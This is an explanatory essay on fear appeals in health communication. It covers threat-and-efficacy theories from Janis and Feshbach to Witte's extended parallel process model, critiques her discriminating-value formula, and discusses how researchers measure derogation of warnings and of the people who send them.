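# Fear control: whether warnings that offer no effective action lead people to attack the message and the messenger

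## Threat, efficacy and the early research on fear appeals

In the psychology of persuasion, fear control means responding to a frightening message by trying to reduce the fear rather than the danger, for instance by deciding that the warning was exaggerated. Since the 1950s, psychologists have proposed several versions of the idea that when a frightening message offers no effective action, people defend themselves against it and sometimes turn on the person who delivered it. Nearly all the research behind this idea concerns health, where the audience can usually do something, such as brush their teeth or stop smoking. How people respond to warnings about nuclear war, climate change or extinction caused by artificial intelligence is a harder question, since no single reader can avert those dangers.

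### Threat, efficacy and fear

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger in order to persuade people to act or change their view. Shen and Dillard (2014), in *Threat, Fear, and Persuasion*, divide it into a threat component and an action component, which usually come in that order.

*Managing Fear to Promote Healthy Change* (Ferrara, Roberto and Witte, 2012) illustrates the components of threat and efficacy with a breast cancer project in rural Bangladesh. Roberto helped to design a live musical show of about 25 minutes that urged women with breast problems to go to a local clinic for free screening. A woman's perceived threat consists of severity, which is how serious she thinks breast cancer is, and susceptibility, which is how likely she thinks she is to get it. Her perceived efficacy also has two parts. Response efficacy is her belief that the recommended action works, here that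 screening finds the cancer early enough to save her life. Self-efficacy is her belief that she can take that action, which means having the time and being able to get to the clinic. A woman can easily have the first belief without the second, as when she is sure that screening saves lives but also sure that she cannot leave her work to go.

Fear is a feeling, which *Effects of Fear and Humor Appeals in Public Service Announcements* defines as a negative, highly aroused state that arises when a person faces a threat outside their control. In the example, fear is the dread the woman feels while she watches, not her opinion about cancer.

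The danger the show depicts, the danger the woman perceives and the fear she feels are easily confused, but the scriptwriter controls only the first. Shen and Dillard cite a 1996 study of public service announcements about HIV/AIDS in which only two thirds of the announcements built as fear appeals produced any fear, and nearly all of them changed more than one emotion. Some researchers therefore prefer the name "threat appeal", which describes the content without implying that it causes fear. In reports of experiments, a "high fear" condition may mean only that the script was gorier, and a listener can become convinced that a disease is serious and likely without feeling afraid.

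The efficacy a message presents can likewise differ from the efficacy its audience perceives. A show that never mentioned the clinic would not reduce the woman's perceived efficacy to zero if she already knew about the clinic, and a show that praised the clinic would not raise her perceived efficacy if she thought screening was useless.

### The dental hygiene experiment

The long argument over fear appeals goes back to an experiment that the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach published in 1953, and which William Allen summarised in *Attitude and Opinion Change*. For 200 Connecticut high school students, they recorded three versions of a 15-minute illustrated lecture on tooth decay, with the same speaker, information about decay and advice on brushing. The Strong Appeal dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body. The Moderate Appeal described those dangers more factually,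 and the Minimal Appeal rarely mentioned them. A fourth group served as a control. The students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, straight after it and a week later.

All three versions of the lecture taught the facts equally well. Students who heard the Minimal Appeal followed the advice most, while those who heard the Strong Appeal did not significantly change their dental practices. A week later, the experimenters exposed the students to a message that contradicted the lecture's main theme, and those who had heard the Minimal Appeal resisted it best.

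Janis and Feshbach hypothesised that a strong appeal is more likely than a mild one to leave listeners with tension that the reassuring advice does not fully relieve, and that this tension motivates them to ignore the threat or play it down. Their paper also classified the emotional reactions that interfere with such messages. According to the summary in *Appeal to fear in health care*, anxious listeners may stop paying attention, become aggressive towards the communicator (most likely by rejecting the arguments), or avoid the subject by forgetting the message, losing interest in it or denying that the threat is important.

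Hostility to the messenger has therefore been part of this line of thought from the beginning, but the experiment gives it only thin support. Students who heard the Strong Appeal disliked the lecture most and complained most about its content, but they also rated it as more interesting and of higher quality than the other groups did. Complaining about unpleasant slides is also milder than attacking the lecturer. Later writers have sometimes overlooked a further limit, which is that every student received the same usable advice. Janis and Feshbach varied how frightening the lecture was but not whether the remedy worked, so they did not manipulate the unrelieved tension that they used to explain the result.

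### Results that pointed the other way

Stuteville (1970), in *Psychic Defenses Against High Fear Appeals*, reports that other researchers replicated the finding several times, although one team could not arouse different degrees of fear about dental hygiene in Air Force recruits. Experiments under somewhat different conditions soon produced contrary results. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues found that a high fear appeal persuaded more Yale seniors to take free tetanus shots than a moderate one did, and Chester Insko's group also found that high fear worked better than low.

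Leventhal, Singer and Jones (1965), in *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and behavior*, report a tetanus experiment that varied both the level of fear and the advice, which was either a general recommendation or a specific plan for getting the shot. According to the abstract, fear improved attitudes and strengthened intentions, but significantly more of the students who received a specific plan got the shot, whatever their level of fear. Some arousal was still necessary for anyone to act. A specific plan is close to what psychologists would later count as support for self-efficacy, since it leaves the reader in less doubt about how to act.

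Chu (1966), in *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, varied the effectiveness of the remedy directly. He had 1,204 schoolchildren hear talks about roundworms, in 18 experimental groups and two control groups, and counted how many then wanted to take a drug against them. More children wanted it when the talk described a greater harm, a likelier harm or a more effective drug. Low efficacy did reduce acceptance, then, but this is a weak sign of any defence against fear. A child who hears that a drug works poorly has a perfectly good reason not to want it. (Chu's milder talks persuaded fewer children but left them more resistant to later counterarguments, which agrees with Janis and Feshbach on that one point.)

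The speaker's credibility also seemed to matter. In a 1965 experiment by Murray Hewgill and Gerald Miller, which *Fear Appeals* summarises, a strong appeal changed attitudes more than a weak one when the speaker was highly credible. When the speaker was meant to seem less credible, the two appeals changed attitudes equally, though this may only mean that the experimenters had failed to lower his credibility.

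### Drive, resistance and the inverted U

Theorists now had to explain why frightening messages worked only some of the time. In the oldest account, the drive model, fear works like thirst. It is unpleasant and relief is rewarding, so people learn to repeat whatever brings relief. Under this model, the woman goes to the clinic if going relieves her dread. If her dread stays or grows, Shen and Dillard explain, she should instead find relief in denial or in avoiding the message.

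Boster and Mongeau (1984), in *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, set out the simplest version as a chain of correlations. Let x be the amount of frightening material in the message, y the fear the audience feels and z the audience's agreement with the advice. If the message works only through felt fear, then

r(xz) = r(xy) × r(yz)

Suppose, for illustration, that frightening content correlates 0.5 with fear and fear correlates 0.4 with agreement. Multiplying these gives a correlation of 0.2 between content and agreement. Under the rival resistance explanation, the second correlation is negative because frightened listeners stop listening, so the result is −0.2. Under either explanation, a study could find no effect of fear appeals if its script frightened no one, because the correlation between content and fear, r(xy), would be zero and so would the product.

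Janis proposed in 1967 that both accounts were right, but at different levels of fear. Agreement should rise with fear up to an optimum and fall beyond it, in an inverted U. He and Leventhal described the stages a year later, in passages that Boster and Mongeau quote. A barely worried listener dismisses the warning with blanket reassurances. A moderately worried one becomes vigilant and looks for a plausible safety measure. A very frightened one falls into rumination and "defensive maneuvers" such as denial, detachment and minimising, which interfere with accepting the advice. In this account, too much fear leads to defensive avoidance, the refusal to attend to a threatening message or to think about it.

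Others predicted the same curve for different reasons. William McGuire argued that fear both drives people to yield to the advice and acts as a cue that makes them resist it. Kenneth Higbee suggested that as fear rises, the danger seems more severe but also less likely to happen. Higbee's explanation doesn't require any psychological defence, since a listener who finds the most gruesome outcome the least probable may simply be judging the odds.

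The hypothesis was hard to test. Janis and Leventhal allowed the optimal level of fear to vary with the content of the message, the situation and the listener's disposition, which gives a family of curves instead of one. An experiment that compares two levels of fear then fits the theory whichever message is more persuasive. If the stronger message is, both levels lay below the optimum, and if the weaker one is, the stronger lay above it. (Later meta-analyses found a straight line when they compared more frightened people with less frightened ones.) The curve also attributes defensive reactions to the amount of fear, whereas the 1953 paper had attributed them to fear that the advice failed to relieve. The 1953 explanation is more important to a theory of warnings that offer no remedy.

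### Danger control and fear control

In his 1970 parallel response model, Leventhal dropped the assumption that fear produces the useful response. He proposed that a frightening message sets off two processes. Danger control is a form of problem solving, in which the listener attends to the danger, looks for information about how to deal with it and considers which responses would work. Fear control is a way of coping with an emotion, in which the listener attends to the fear and tries to reduce it. Shen and Dillard quote some of the ways Leventhal thought people do this: they avoid the subject, "quiet internal signals" and "dull awareness of external danger".

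In the Bangladeshi example, a woman who asks a neighbour when the clinic opens is controlling the danger. One who leaves halfway through the show and keeps herself busy for the rest of the day is controlling her fear. She may well feel better, but her risk of dying of breast cancer has not changed. Leventhal's phrases refer to neither the show nor its organisers, but disparaging them could also be a way to control fear, because a woman who concludes that the organisers are scaremongers believes she has less to fear.

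The two processes are separate in principle but can compete, and the outcome depends on which one dominates. Leventhal did not specify what determines this, and his readers drew incompatible predictions from the model. Shen and Dillard take it to imply that the most frightened people will be the most likely to reject the message. Leventhal himself, as quoted by Boster and Mongeau, expected that "for the most part there will be positive associations between fear and persuasion". Brian Sternthal and Samuel Craig derived an inverted-U relationship from the model in 1974. R. W. Rogers objected a year later that it does not identify which features of a message trigger which process, and Boster and Mongeau concluded that a theory compatible with every result is unfalsifiable. That criticism seems fair of the model's predictions, but the distinction between the two processes has lasted much better,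 because it separates two things that had both been described as a failed warning.

### Protection motivation theory

Rogers wanted variables that an experimenter could put into a message and measure. In *A Protection Motivation Theory of Fear Appeals and Attitude Change* (1975), he presented his account as a special case of expectancy-value theory, the family of theories in which people act on how likely an outcome is and how much they care about it. A fear appeal, on this view, supplies three pieces of information: how bad the event would be, how probable it is if the person does nothing, and how well the recommended response would work. The person's perceptions of these multiply to produce protection motivation, the drive to take protective steps:

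protection motivation = noxiousness × probability × efficacy

Because the terms are multiplied, motivation is zero if any one of them is zero. On this account, a woman who is certain that breast cancer kills and that she is likely to get it would still have no motivation to be screened if she thought screening was worthless.

Rogers's own later work did not support the multiplication. Rogers (1985), in *Attitude Change and Information Integration in Fear Appeals*, gave 89 undergraduates information about a hypothetical danger and varied its noxiousness, its probability and the efficacy of the response. Their intentions fitted a sum of these factors, not a product, which means that a more serious danger strengthens the intention to act even when the remedy is poor. The study was small and the hazard imaginary, but the choice of rule matters less here than it might seem. Without an effective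 remedy, a product falls to zero and a sum is only smaller, so neither rule can describe a warning that backfires and makes a person hostile to it.

By 1983 the theory had gained a fourth belief, self-efficacy. Maddux and Rogers (1983), in *Protection Motivation and Self-Efficacy*, had 153 student smokers read bogus essays that varied how likely and how serious the health consequences of smoking were, how much quitting would reduce the risk, and how capable a smoker was of controlling the habit. In the revised theory, as *When information security depends on font size* describes it, people make two appraisals. In the first they weigh severity, vulnerability and fear against the rewards of carrying on as they are. In the second they weigh response efficacy and self-efficacy against the costs of the response, such as a day's wages lost to a clinic visit. Fear has a small role in this theory.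 *Behavioral Research*, a page from the US National Cancer Institute, describes the underlying view as being that the cognitions produced the effect and fear merely accompanied them.

This theory explained well why people accept advice, and its rewards and costs partly explained why others do not. It explained much less about what people do instead. Ferrara and colleagues complain that the earlier theories put everyone who failed to adopt the advice into a single "no response" category. Two women may both stay away from the clinic, one because the show never worried her and the other because it terrified her and she has since persuaded herself that it was propaganda. A count of clinic visits doesn't distinguish between them. The complaint is a little unfair to Janis and Leventhal, who both wrote a good deal about defences, and Kim Witte, who co-wrote the chapter, had her own theory to replace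 theirs. But it does describe a gap in Rogers's theory. In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals*, Witte (1992) tried to fill that gap by combining Leventhal's two processes with Rogers's variables in what she called the extended parallel process model.

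## How the extended parallel process model predicts fear control

In the extended parallel process model, people judge the danger first and then the remedy. The model predicts avoidance, denial or anger when they judge the danger to be serious and the remedy to be inadequate. Earlier theories could explain experiments in which more frightening messages persuaded more people. Witte, who developed the model, also wanted to explain experiments in which persuasion rose with fear and then fell, and boomerangs, in which a message left people less inclined to take the advice than before. To explain these results, she gave fear a causal role again, after Rogers had reduced it almost to a by-product.

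### The two appraisals

A person who hears a frightening message first appraises the threat. If she thinks the danger is trivial or unlikely to reach her, she doesn't go on to consider the remedy. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 two US federal agencies announced that 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but hardly anyone responded. People underestimated how serious radon was and tended to believe that their own homes had less of it than average. Those who thought their own radon problem was serious were more inclined to test.

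Witte interprets this as low perceived threat, and she may be right. But a worried person might also decide "my house is probably fine" in order to stop worrying, and a survey taken afterwards would record low perceived threat in both cases.

If the threat seems serious and likely, the person then appraises efficacy, weighing her beliefs about the recommended response against her beliefs about the danger. Someone who knows she is at risk of skin cancer and trusts sunscreen to prevent it starts wearing sunscreen, which is danger control. Someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen to help becomes more afraid, and at some point she starts to deal with the fear instead of the danger, for example by deciding not to think about skin cancer. This is fear control. In Witte's model, perceived threat determines how strongly a person reacts, and perceived efficacy determines whether she controls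 the danger or the fear.

Witte's three fear control responses are defensive avoidance, minimising or denying the danger, and reactance, which she measures as a feeling that the message is manipulative. She also expects people who feel helpless to get angry. In one passage they lash out at "those perceived as producing the threat", and in another they become angry at the communicator "for using blatant manipulation techniques". Only anger at the communicator is hostility to a warning, since villagers who shout at the managers of a leaking chemical plant have probably believed the warning about the leak.

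Some of her examples of fear control look more like attempts to reduce the danger. She includes angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor and quotes a grassroots activist who said, "I stayed in it because I got so angry". The protesters may want the reactor closed or made safer. That would be danger control by a group whose members could not control the danger alone. The 1995 chapter has no separate category for this.

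The drawbacks of a remedy also fit awkwardly into the model. Ferrara and colleagues describe a focus group in rural Namibia at which a pregnant woman said she would rather her baby died than take a drug that reduces the risk of passing on HIV. She was afraid that if she took the drug and fed the baby on formula, her community would cast them both out. Neither money nor access was the obstacle. She was constantly afraid of AIDS, so her perceived threat was high, and she may have believed both that the drug worked and that she was able to take it. Rogers's theory includes her reason among the response costs. In Witte's model it has to count as low self-efficacy, so she appears to be managing her fear even though she refused the drug after weighing a terrible consequence of taking it.

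### The critical point

In Witte's model, the "critical point" is the moment when perceived threat begins to outweigh perceived efficacy. Whether and when people reach it depends on their confidence in the remedy. People with great confidence never reach it, so they become more willing to act as the message becomes more threatening. People with very little confidence reach it at once and reject the message as soon as they take the danger seriously. People with moderate confidence become more willing to accept the advice as the threat grows, until the danger suddenly seems insurmountable and they give up on the advice. Their acceptance follows the inverted U that Janis had proposed, but Witte expects that pattern only in this group.

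The extended parallel process model improves on the older theories because it makes a prediction that experiments could contradict. If people have little faith in the remedy, a more frightening message should make them less willing to follow the advice.

For an audience with moderate confidence, though, the model has the same weakness as Janis's curve, since it fits whichever of two messages turns out to be more persuasive. To rule out either result, a researcher would have to locate the critical point before running the experiment. Witte does not locate it, but says it probably depends on the topic, the population and the individual.

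It is hard to see how she could have done better, because threat and efficacy have no common unit. A woman's belief that breast cancer is deadly and her belief that the clinic is good at finding it are judgements about different things. The theory has no rule for how much trust in the clinic it takes to balance a given amount of dread.

Behaviour alone doesn't show whether people have passed the critical point into fear control. Ferrara and colleagues explain that the model predicts people will follow the advice most when threat and efficacy are both high, and about equally little under the other three combinations of high and low. Researchers therefore have to ask directly about avoidance or derogation to detect fear control.

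### Does fear or low efficacy cause the rejection?

Two of Witte's twelve propositions seem to contradict each other. Roberto, Zhou and Lu (2021), in *The Effects of Perceived Threat and Efficacy on College Students’ Social Distancing*, quote both from her 1992 article as "fear causes maladaptive responses" and "cognitions about efficacy are unrelated to maladaptive responses". Maladaptive responses are the fear control responses, such as avoiding the subject or dismissing the message. But according to the same model, low efficacy leads a frightened person to those responses.

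The propositions are compatible if low efficacy works only by making people more afraid. Witte does describe it that way in 1995, when she writes that high threat combined with low efficacy heightens fear, and that the heightened fear sets off the defences. Suppose that, among people who all think a danger is serious, perceived efficacy correlates −0.5 with fear, and fear correlates 0.4 with derogating the message. If efficacy affects derogation only through fear, then

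r(efficacy, derogation) = −0.5 × 0.4 = −0.2

Even on this reading, people with less faith in the remedy derogate the message more. The relation disappears only among people who are equally afraid, so "unrelated" would have to mean that efficacy and derogation are not directly related.

The propositions would also be consistent if efficacy predicted whether people become defensive but not how defensive they become. Once a person had passed the critical point, how far her confidence fell below it would make no difference.

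Roberto and colleagues surveyed 164 American undergraduates in April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic. The students rated the threat of the virus, the efficacy of social distancing, and how fearful, anxious and scared online information about the virus made them. They also reported whether they tuned this information out and whether they thought it was exaggerated, which was the measure of derogation. The statistical model included both fear and efficacy, so it estimated the link between efficacy and rejection with fear held constant. Students who rated the efficacy of distancing lower tuned out more and derogated the information more. More fearful students tuned out less, and fear had no significant relation to derogation. Both findings about fear go against Witte's propositions, in line with the mixed record Popova found in her 2012 review. The model's variables accounted for 69% of the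 variation in students' intentions to keep their distance but only 20% of the variation in derogation.

It was not a severe test, however. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students rated distancing 4.17 for effectiveness and 3.99 for ease on average, so few of them can have felt helpless. A bigger problem is that they reported their fear and their defences in the same questionnaire, and fear control, if it succeeds, reduces fear. A student who had calmed herself by deciding that the news was hyped would report much derogation and little fear. Enough students like her would make fear and derogation look unrelated or even negatively related, although their fear had caused their derogation. A fair test has to measure fear first and the defences later. Surveys that measure both at once can neither refute the model nor support it.

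### Subtracting threat from efficacy

Health campaigners wanted to know which process was dominant in their audience before they wrote a message. Witte's 1995 chapter offers them a formula for what she calls the discriminating value:

discriminating value = standardised perceived efficacy − standardised perceived threat

A positive value indicates danger control, a negative value indicates fear control, and zero is the critical point. Standardising the scores, by expressing each as a number of standard deviations above or below the audience's average, lets a researcher compare the threat and efficacy scales. Witte's worked examples use raw totals instead, subtracting threat from efficacy. A person who scores 22 for threat and 7 for efficacy gets −15, and one who scores 22 for threat and 23 for efficacy gets +1.

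Witte and three colleagues published the questionnaire that goes with this approach, the Risk Behavior Diagnosis Scale, in 1996. In the version that Roberto and colleagues adapted, people rate three statements about each of the four beliefs from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The ratings add up to a threat score and an efficacy score, each ranging from 6 to 30. Suppose three women, whose names and answers are invented, fill it in after the Bangladeshi show about breast cancer screening.

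| | Amina | Rehana | Salma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptibility | 12 | 4 | 3 |
| Severity | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| **Perceived threat** | **26** | **14** | **10** |
| Response efficacy | 13 | 4 | 8 |
| Self-efficacy | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| **Perceived efficacy** | **20** | **8** | **16** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **−6** | **−6** | **+6** |

Amina thinks that breast cancer is deadly and that she will probably get it. She trusts the screening but can't see how she would get away from work to have it. The model predicts that she will control her fear. Rehana is sure that she won't get breast cancer. She has given the clinic little thought and has a low opinion of it. Her score is −6, the same as Amina's, so the formula assigns her to fear control too, although the model predicts that she will ignore the show. Salma is even less worried than Rehana and thinks slightly better of the clinic, so the formula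 predicts that she will act to protect herself from a danger she doesn't believe in.

Standardising the scores does not solve the problem. Suppose the audience averages 20 on both scales, with a standard deviation of 5. Amina is then 1.2 standard deviations above average on threat and average on efficacy, so subtracting threat from efficacy gives −1.2. Rehana is 1.2 below average on threat and 2.4 below on efficacy, which also gives −1.2.

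Standardising the scores also creates a new difficulty, because each person's score depends on everyone else's answers. If Amina had seen the show in a more frightened village, where the average was 26 for threat and 18 for efficacy, the same answers would have given her 0 for threat and +0.4 for efficacy, moving her into danger control. Since standardised scores always average zero, the formula will usually put about half of any audience into fear control, however calm and confident that audience is. When Witte applied it to two groups of students, it divided them 20 to 19 and 78 to 67.

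The model already has a remedy for this problem, which is to assess threat first and compare it with efficacy only if the threat is high. Witte herself called the formula a rough cut, but researchers have kept using the subtraction alone. *Risk perception related to COVID-19 among the Iranian general population*, for instance, treats any negative value as meaning that a person is engaging in fear control and is probably not taking precautions.

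Other researchers judge threat and efficacy separately. Ferrara and colleagues describe a scheme by Rajiv Rimal and Kevin Real that sorts people into four groups: responsive (high risk, high efficacy), avoidance (high risk, low efficacy), proactive (low risk, high efficacy) and indifference (low on both). The study *Risk perception and behavior in Egyptian adolescent pesticide applicators* used a similar scheme, with an average rating of 4 as the cut-off for "high". By that cut-off, Amina, who averages 4.3 for threat and 3.3 for efficacy, has high threat and low efficacy, while Rehana is indifferent. The Egyptian study swaps two of the labels and calls people like Amina "pro-active", so its groups can't be matched to Rimal and Real's by name. A cut-off of 4 is as arbitrary as a cut-off of zero, but it does distinguish Amina's fear from Rehana's indifference.

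Adding the scores for the two kinds of efficacy also lets a high score hide a low one. Amina's total of 20 is respectable only because her faith in the screening makes up for her doubt that she can get to the clinic, and no amount of faith in the screening will get her there. Roberto and colleagues therefore multiply the two scores.

### Witte's studies of AIDS prevention

Witte tested her ideas on messages about AIDS. *The role of threat and efficacy in AIDS prevention* (Witte, 1991) reports an experiment that promoted condom use and crossed three levels of threat with two levels of efficacy. Her 1995 chapter applies the discriminating value to two more data sets, one from 40 students and one from 146 students in a larger project on the same subject.

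The 146 students were sexually active, had no long-term monogamous partner and had never taken a course on AIDS or sexuality. Each read a message that combined text from a public health brochure, the story of a fictional AIDS patient, a passage about condoms and four photographs. The threat material covered how severe AIDS is and how likely the reader was to get it. The efficacy material covered how well condoms prevent it and how easy they are to use. Witte kept the length, the order of the arguments and the number of pictures the same across the messages. Six weeks later, 115 of the students returned to report what they had done since.

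Nearly everyone in earlier pilot work had called AIDS extremely serious, so Witte measured perceived severity by asking the students to rank dying of AIDS against six other ways of dying, including drowning, torture and being buried alive in sand.

She measured rejection in three ways. For defensive avoidance, students completed the sentence "my first instinct was to" by choosing a point between wanting and not wanting to protect themselves from AIDS, or between wanting and not wanting to think about it. For minimisation, they said whether the message was distorted, overblown, exaggerated, overstated or boring. For perceived manipulation, they said whether it had deliberately tried to manipulate their feelings. The avoidance measure is odd because students who do not want to protect themselves have a weak intention to act, which is not the same as refusing to think about the subject.

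Witte then compared students whose efficacy score was higher than their threat score with students whose threat score was higher. The p-value in the last column is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two groups did not really differ. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| Response | Students in study | Efficacy higher | Threat higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
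| Defensive avoidance | 40 | 1.77 | 2.36 | below 0.05 |
| Perceived manipulation | 40 | 2.99 | 3.53 | 0.10 |
| Defensive avoidance | 146 | 2.02 | 2.26 | 0.34 |
| Perceived manipulation | 146 | 2.40 | 2.53 | 0.47 |
| Minimisation | 146 | 2.39 | 2.14 | 0.14 |

In the smaller study, students in the supposed fear control group avoided the threat more and felt somewhat more manipulated. In the larger one, none of the three differences was significant. The difference in minimisation, the measure closest to message derogation, was in the opposite direction to the model's prediction, with the students who should have been controlling the danger more inclined to call the message exaggerated. Those students did have more favourable attitudes to condoms (5.59 against 5.08, a significant difference), but the two groups had almost identical intentions to use them.

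Witte presented the figures as preliminary and asked readers to look at the pattern of averages rather than their statistical significance. To explain the result for minimisation, she suggested that people who already protect themselves may dismiss a message they feel they don't need. That is quite plausible, but it weakens the link between derogation and fear, because someone who calls a warning overblown may feel safe rather than frightened.

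These comparisons also grouped students by their beliefs rather than by the message they had read. A student who distrusts public health campaigns might doubt a campaign's claims about condoms and feel manipulated by it, with no fear involved. To show that low efficacy causes rejection, an experimenter has to randomly assign some readers to a message that lowers efficacy and see whether they reject it more than other readers reject theirs.

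### Absent and negative efficacy information

A writer can make a message low in efficacy by leaving out the remedy (absent efficacy information) or by saying that the remedy fails or is too hard to carry out (negative efficacy information). The model treats the two slightly differently.

Witte says that when a message doesn't explain how to avert a threat, people rely on their past experience and existing beliefs. Later in the same chapter, she says they are more likely to go into fear control. Both statements can be true only if most of the audience doesn't already know of a remedy. Most students have heard of condoms, even if a leaflet on AIDS doesn't mention them, but someone who lives near a nuclear power station may have no idea what to do in an accident.

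Witte's best example of absent information concerns nuclear power. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, European governments tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11% of people wanted information about the risk of an accident. Another 40% wanted to know about measures to protect the public if one happened, and 43% wanted to know about preventing accidents and the consequences of exposure to radioactivity. The poll supports her view that people want to hear what can be done, but it does not show that those who were not told became hostile to the officials or stopped thinking about the subject.

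Negative information should lower perceived efficacy more reliably, because it can discourage someone who already knew of a remedy. If the Bangladeshi show had claimed that screening rarely saves anyone and that the queue at the clinic lasts two days, even a woman who knew about the clinic might have lost confidence. But she could also respond for reasons unrelated to managing fear. She might believe the show and sensibly stay at home, like the children in Chu's experiment who did not want a drug that worked poorly. Or she might have good evidence that the show was wrong, because screening had saved her sister, yet her answers to a questionnaire on message derogation would still be scored as defensive.

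An experiment that finds more derogation under "low efficacy" is hard to interpret without knowing what its readers saw. If the warning left out the remedy, some readers will have thought of one themselves, and the true effect of helplessness may be larger than the measured effect. If the warning said that the remedy fails, some of the derogation may be disagreement with that claim.

Witte's practical advice is only about supplying missing information. For an audience already in fear control, she recommends leaving out the threat and talking only about ways to avert it. When experts are unsure how large a risk is, she recommends that they say so and offer specific steps people can take. Neither recommendation helps a speaker who has no effective step to offer.

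## Derogation distinguished from denial, avoidance and reactance

In her AIDS studies, Witte counted complaints that a message was overblown or manipulative as signs of fear control. A student who calls a leaflet overblown is criticising the leaflet, but one who calls it manipulative is also accusing whoever wrote it. Researchers have often combined both kinds of complaint into a single score.

Message derogation means disparaging a message, for example as exaggerated, pointless or misleading. Source derogation means disparaging the person or organization that sent it, by attacking their motives, competence or honesty. Either can occur without the other. A patient may trust her doctor but find his leaflet ridiculous, and a voter may despise the health minister but believe his warning about measles.

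### One warning and five reactions

Suppose a health department puts a photograph of diseased lungs on cigarette packs, above a warning that smoking causes fatal lung disease. Five smokers each buy a pack.

| What the smoker says or does | Name for the reaction | What the smoker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| "That picture is ridiculously exaggerated." | Message derogation | The warning |
| "The people at the health department don't know what they're talking about." | Source derogation | The sender |
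| "My grandfather smoked until he was ninety, so I'll be fine." | Denial of the danger | The danger |
| Moves the cigarettes into a plain tin and throws the pack away | Defensive avoidance | Any reminder of the danger |
| "Nobody tells me when to stop," and angrily lights another | Reactance | The pressure to stop |

The smoker with the long-lived grandfather thinks the warning is true of other people, so she may have no objection to it. The one with the tin has expressed no opinion of the warning or its source. Avoidance also makes derogation harder, because people have to look at a warning to find fault with it. The angry smoker may believe that cigarettes will kill him and that the health department is competent, but he objects to being pressured.

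Real remarks usually mix these responses. "They're exaggerating to protect their budget" disparages both the message and the sender, and implies that the danger is smaller than the warning claims. Denial can also lead to source derogation. Someone who has decided that a danger isn't real must still explain why officials keep warning about it, and dishonesty and incompetence are the obvious explanations.

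None of these labels settles whether a criticism is fair. Some warnings are exaggerated and some officials do lie.

### How questionnaires mix the message with the sender

Hall, Sheeran and colleagues (2016), in *Reactance to Health Warnings Scale*, tried to separate the different objections people have to a warning. They wrote 87 statements about warnings on cigarette packs and asked American smokers to rate each from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). They then used factor analysis, which finds sets of statements that people tend to answer alike, and kept nine sets of three statements. The averages below come from 510 smokers who saw warnings with pictures.

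| Set | One of its three statements | Smokers' average |
|---|---|---|
| Common knowledge | "I already knew about the harms in this warning" | 4.13 |
| Discounting | "I'll quit long before I suffer the health effect in this warning" | 3.25 |
| Government | "The government shouldn't require warnings like this on packs" | 3.22 |
| Manipulation | "This warning is trying to manipulate me" | 2.95 |
| Personal attack | "This warning tells me that I'm stupid" | 2.85 |
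| Anger | "This warning annoys me" | 2.78 |
| Derogation | "This warning is useless" | 2.39 |
| Exaggeration | "The health effect on this warning is overblown" | 2.30 |
| Self-relevance | "This warning is not relevant to me" | 2.28 |

The typical smoker in this sample already knew the information in the warning and did not think it was exaggerated. She was close to neutral on whether it was meant to manipulate her. A person can evidently accept the facts in a warning and still feel manipulated by it.

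Among smokers, the exaggeration and manipulation scores correlated at 0.56, so each accounted for about 31% of the variance in the other. A researcher who adds the two scores together loses most of the information that separates people who doubt the facts from people who resent the tactics.

Even this long questionnaire hardly measures source derogation. None of the 27 statements is about whether the people behind the warning are honest or competent. The manipulation statements come closest, but they refer to "this warning" and not to whoever produced it, so a smoker who agrees may be accusing the government or may only mean that the picture is emotive. The government statements are about what the state should be allowed to do. A libertarian could agree with all three and still think the officials who designed the label are honest and well informed.

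Researchers also use these names inconsistently. Hall and colleagues' scale, which is meant to measure reactance, includes "derogation" and "exaggeration" as separate sets of complaints, and "derogation" covers only complaints that a warning is pointless, stupid or useless. According to Hall and colleagues, researchers testing Witte's model have also used "reactance" for a combination of perceived manipulation, minimisation and message derogation. Some of these researchers call denial of the danger "issue derogation". A paper that reports "more derogation" or "more reactance" may therefore be about any of several reactions, and a reader has to check the wording of the questions to know which.

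Researchers also disagree about how to classify avoidance. Witte lists both avoidance and reactance as ways to control fear. Hall and colleagues treat avoidance as a result of reactance and measured it separately, asking smokers, for instance, how likely they would be to try not to think about the warning.

### Jokes about the Tips campaign

A questionnaire can only record the reactions its designers thought of. *LMFAO! Humor as a response to fear* (Abril, Szczypka and Emery, 2017) instead examined what people wrote unprompted on Twitter about the 2012 Tips from Former Smokers campaign. The campaign's advertisements, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), showed former smokers living with the damage from smoking.

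Eight people working in pairs read a random sample of 1,400 tweets and sorted them by whether the writer accepted, rejected or disregarded the campaign's message. The pairs agreed reasonably well, with a kappa of 0.75, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The researchers used the sorted tweets to train a classifier, a program that estimates a tweet's category from its words, and ran it on all 193,491 tweets about the campaign. They analysed 14,281 tweets, about 7% of the total, as fear control.

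Denial, defensive avoidance and reactance all appeared among these 14,281 tweets, as Witte's model predicts. But most of the tweets were jokes, which aren't on her list of fear control responses.

Jokes are hard to classify. A joke can belittle the advertisement or mock the agency behind it, but it can also be a frightened person's way of coping with a picture she believes, and a teenager who was never frightened can make the same joke. Abril and colleagues inferred fear control from what people wrote and did not measure how afraid they were, so their count shows how people talked about the campaign but not why. The jokes were not obviously a response to helplessness either, since the advertisements told viewers where to get help with quitting. Tweets also understate avoidance, because someone who refuses to think about a campaign is unlikely to tweet about it.

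Laughter was also the most common form of rejection in *Attitudes towards the ‘Shisha No Thanks’ campaign video*, which analysed about 5,000 Facebook comments on a video warning against shisha, tobacco smoked through a water pipe. The researchers classed 1,010 comments (20.2%) as dismissive. Most of these came from people laughing at the video, though some only declared their love of shisha. Another 124 comments (2.5%) were classed as sceptical. This category combines people who called the facts "fake news" (message derogation) with people who suspected the government of wanting them to smoke taxed cigarettes instead (source derogation). The published total does not separate the two, so at most 2.5% of comments accused the sender of a hidden motive in this way.

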